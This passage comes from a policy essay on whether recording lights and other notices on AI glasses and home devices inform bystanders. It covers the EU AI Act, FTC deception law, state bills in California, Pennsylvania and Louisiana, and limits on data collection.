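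*Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a guide by the law firm Goodwin, confirms that these duties have applied since 2 August 2026. An amending regulation that took effect in July postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 but left most of Article 50 in place. According to the law firm Cobalt, the exception was the duty to mark AI-generated content, for which generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL puts the maximum fine for breaching Article 50 at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

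Article 50 would do little for the dinner guest. If the kitchen assistant analysed guests' moods, the duty to tell them would fall on whoever used the system, but the Act excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. For home robots, the article requires a maker to disclose that people are talking to a machine, but not that a remote operator has started watching through its camera. Any duty to disclose the remote viewing would have to come from the GDPR.

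### Deception, recording and collection in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. Calo notes that the FTC has called notice the "most fundamental" of its privacy principles, and that in the decade to about 2010 it seldom acted unless a company had failed to give notice, had clearly inadequate security, or both.

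The FTC's 2009 case against the retailer Sears shows that true statements in the small print may not be enough. Sears paid customers to install software that it said would track their online browsing. The software also collected details such as bank statements and prescription records, which Sears disclosed only deep in a long licence agreement. The FTC treated this as deceptive because the prominent description gave customers the wrong impression.

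A misleading light could raise the same problem. Knake points out that a Meta product page describes the light on the company's glasses as a signal that the camera is active, while Meta's policy paper explains that the light stays off during AI functions. A regulator could argue that the policy paper doesn't correct the impression the product page gives. The case would be harder to make for bystanders, who bought nothing and probably read neither document.

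CBS News' *Texas AG investigates Meta over AI glasses, citing privacy concerns* reports that Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton opened an investigation into Meta's glasses in May 2026. Paxton said the glasses' light was easy to hide and did not come on in an "always enabled" mode. Meta replied that the questions seemed to come from reporting that "doesn't reflect the full picture". According to the National Law Review, Paxton's office is examining whether Meta misrepresented how it uses consumers' data, and a Texas law on biometric data also gives the office grounds to act. That law requires a company to inform people and get their consent before it captures their face geometry for a commercial purpose, and a light could at most inform them.

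In March 2026, three Democratic senators raised a similar concern with Meta about its reported plans for facial recognition. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) says a wearer of Meta's glasses could scan thousands of faces in a day, with no practical way for bystanders to know or consent. The senators asked whether people caught on camera could have their biometric data deleted, and whether Meta would use it to train its models. Law360's *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks* reports that two Democratic senators opened another inquiry in October, into allegations that Meta trains AI on sensitive images of people who had not consented.

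Recording laws allow simpler signals than privacy laws do. Under federal law and in most states, one participant in a conversation can record it without telling the others. California is among the states that require everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. Its Supreme Court held in 2006 that a business complies if it tells callers at the start that it will record, because people who stay on the line have in effect agreed. The business can do this in one sentence, without saying who will listen or how long it will keep the recording.

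Under California's definition of a confidential conversation, a signal could also weaken the legal claims of the people it is meant to protect. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1130* (2026) explains that the definition excludes conversations that the participants "may reasonably expect" somebody to overhear or record. The maker of the kitchen assistant could argue that a glowing ring gave guests reason to expect a recording, even if they hadn't noticed the ring.

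California's privacy law requires a business that collects personal information to tell people, at or before collection, what kinds it collects, why, how long it keeps them and whether it sells or shares them. The state's regulations let a business give this notice aloud when it collects data by phone or in person, and let a shop put up a sign that directs customers to the full notice online. A spoken summary or printed label could work the same way, but a light alone could not. Lee, Loring and colleagues (2026) count 22 states with comprehensive privacy laws in *Louisiana Becomes the Twenty-Second Privacy State*. Most of those laws require an accessible privacy notice but don't require businesses to give it to people at the moment of collection.

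### Bills on wearable recorders

California's SB 1130 would have banned the sale of wearable recording devices without a light, sound or other indicator prominent enough for a reasonable person nearby to know that the device was recording. It would also have banned products for disabling the indicator and made disabling it a crime. The requirement would have applied to devices sold from 2028, and breaking the rules on recording or on disabling indicators could have led to up to a year in jail (Sataua, 2026, *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules*).

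A coalition of business groups led by TechNet, a trade association, argued that the bill defined wearable recorders too broadly. The definition covered any device worn on the body that could record or send data to another device, which could include the earpieces restaurant staff use to talk to each other. The coalition also wanted the wearer, not the manufacturer, to be liable for unlawful recordings, but it didn't object to liability for people who knowingly sell products to disable the light. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. He agreed that the problem needed legislation, but thought that existing laws already covered much of the problem and that including devices such as certain smartwatches would cause confusion.

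TechNet's point about earpieces is a good reason to narrow the definition, but it doesn't weaken the case for an indicator on camera glasses. Existing laws also don't help with a problem that Consumer Reports raised in support of the bill. A woman noticed during a waxing appointment that the technician was wearing Meta glasses. The technician told her they weren't recording, but the woman had no way to check.

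Pennsylvania's House Bill 2603 is weaker. Its main clause, quoted in Gizmodo's *Smart Glasses Would Legally Require a Recording Light Under Proposed Law*, would prohibit people from recording others without their "actual knowledge" if the device has no visual indicator or somebody has disabled the indicator. A wearer whose light worked would not break this clause, even if nobody saw the light. Retailers would also have to tell buyers about the state's recording laws, according to the Pennsylvania House Democrats' *Ciresi introduces bill requiring smart glasses to have visible indicator when recording*.

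A House committee advanced the bill, with a ban on biometric identification, on 7 October 2026, Targeted News Service reports. The state's two-year legislative session was almost over by then. Bills that do not pass by the end of the session have to start again, according to The Express' *As Pennsylvania’s legislature wraps up its session, many bipartisan bills are poised to fail* (2026).

Louisiana's law on recording with glasses requires wearers to tell people, but doesn't mention a light. According to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 965 (HB 410)* (2026), since August 2026 people who use glasses to record or transcribe a conversation they are part of have had to specifically notify everyone else in it. However, hosts may record guests in their own homes without telling them, and the law doesn't apply to wearers who film other people's conversations without taking part. Anyone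 who sues also has to prove actual damages. Louisiana Illuminator's *Rise of ‘manfluencers’ leads Louisiana to propose update to its in-person recording rules* (2026) reports that the original bill required everyone's consent, but lawmakers changed this to notice.

Since August, a second Louisiana law has also required health professionals to say aloud that they are recording before they use AI to transcribe an appointment (Tran, 2026, *This Encounter is Being Recorded*). Tran, a lawyer for an insurer of doctors, advises that a sign or form can't replace the spoken statement. The patient will almost certainly hear it in time, which makes it more effective than most recording lights. But a doctor can legally keep recording even if the patient objects, so the patient's only sure way to refuse may be to leave.

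### Prescribing a signal or testing its effect

Camera phones in Japan and South Korea have made a shutter sound for about two decades, though neither country's parliament required it. Japanese phone companies adopted the sound voluntarily to deter people from secretly photographing women, and a South Korean industry standard from 2004 set its volume at 60 to 68 decibels. The sound is uniform and easy to check, but people can avoid it by using silent camera apps or phones bought abroad. It also annoys people taking ordinary photos. In a 2023 survey of 3,851 people by South Korea's Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission, about 85 percent wanted to be able to turn the sound off.

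Calo sees potential in goal-based rules, which require a notice to achieve a certain result and let companies choose the design. The rules and bills on recording devices differ in their approach.

| Rule | What it requires | Would a working signal that nobody recognises comply? |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean phone standard | A shutter sound of a set volume | Yes |
| Pennsylvania bill | A visual indicator that nobody has disabled | Yes |
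| California bill (vetoed) | An indicator that would make a reasonable person nearby aware | No |
| German ban on disguised cameras | Recording that the person affected can clearly recognise | No |
| Louisiana glasses law | Specific notice to everyone in the conversation | Probably not |

The German case shows that a rule about results achieves little if nobody has to measure them. The network agency and the Hamburg authority disagreed about the same product, and only the Hamburg authority had tested it. The Irish and Italian regulators rightly asked for evidence in 2021, but the company was already selling the glasses. A stronger rule would require that evidence before the product went on sale.

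Suppose a law required at least 80 percent of bystanders to know that a device is recording them. In a test with 100 people, at least 87 would have to know before a regulator could be 95 percent confident that the true share was above 80 percent. The result would depend as much on the question asked as on the number of people tested. The large red symbol in the webcam experiments would have failed a test of whether people at the computer knew the camera was recording, even though it could have passed a test of whether they noticed the symbol.

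Companies could also design a test to get the result they want, for example by recruiting people who already know the product or by running it in a dim room. An independent laboratory would have to set the conditions, including bright sunlight and participants busy with something else.

People learn a signal more easily if every product uses the same one, which is an advantage of prescribed signals that such tests would miss. A design that does well in a single test could still confuse people who meet five different designs in a week. HateAid has called for binding design rules, such as colour-coded markings on cameras. A regulator could test several designs and prescribe the best one. Calo also suggests safe harbours, which protect companies from liability if they meet certain conditions. A small maker could then adopt a proven design without paying for its own study.

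A legally prescribed notice can also mislead people and be hard to change. California requires websites that collect personal information to link conspicuously to their privacy policy, with the word "privacy" in the link. Many people misread that word as a promise of privacy.

### Limiting collection outright

Notice helps only people who can act on it, and bystanders often can't. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, told Soares that people recorded by smart glasses first have to find out they were filmed, then approach the wearer and ask for the footage to be deleted. Scholars whom Calo cites, including Fred Cate, therefore favour limits on what companies may do with data, whether or not the companies have given notice.

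Campaigners apply this argument most strongly to facial recognition. In a letter published by the ACLU of Massachusetts (2026), 75 organisations urged Meta to halt and publicly disavow its plans for the feature on its glasses. The privacy group EPIC (2026) told Colorado's attorney general that the feature must not reach the market. Neither EPIC nor the 75 organisations asked for a better light. In the Netherlands, campaign and consumer groups have asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's AI glasses and stop the company from training AI on recordings of people there. Soares reports that a ruling is due by 24 December. The Dutch privacy regulator has advised consumers not to buy camera glasses for general use for now and urged venues to ban them.

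Opponents of new limits reply that the law should punish misuse of a technology rather than restrict the technology itself. Ambrose (2026), in *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*, recommends enforcing existing laws and passing a comprehensive federal privacy law. Existing laws can be used to punish a wearer who films in a changing room, but the victim has to find out first. These laws also do less to control what the glasses' maker does with ordinary footage, which may involve no misuse by the wearer.

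Another reply is that limits can block useful services nobody has thought of yet. Calo's example is a ban on storing search queries, which would also have prevented services that depend on long-term search trends. This is a strong objection to broad bans, but narrower limits avoid much of it. A rule could let glasses translate a menu but prohibit the maker from storing images of the faces in the background. Facial recognition is harder to limit because it could help blind people, as Markey's office acknowledges, but an exemption for them would still expose the people around them to identification.

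The argument that people want different amounts of privacy applies to the owner of the kitchen assistant, who can choose another product, but not to the guest or Marta, because somebody else chose for them.

The GDPR already limits collection to some extent, since it allows companies to process only the data they need for a stated purpose. But in October 2026, the EU's member states agreed on a position that would loosen the rules by explicitly recognising a company's "legitimate interest" as a legal basis for training AI on personal data. Soares reports that the position also drops an unconditional right to object that the Commission had proposed, so companies could sometimes continue despite an objection. These changes are not yet law.

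Limits on collection are also hard to enforce. A bystander can look for a light, but nobody outside a company can see whether it has kept a photo or trained a model on it. Theresia Crone, an activist who spoke to Soares, says it is very difficult to prove that a company used someone's data for training. A limit would therefore need inspectors with access to the company's systems, or a design that keeps the data from reaching the company.
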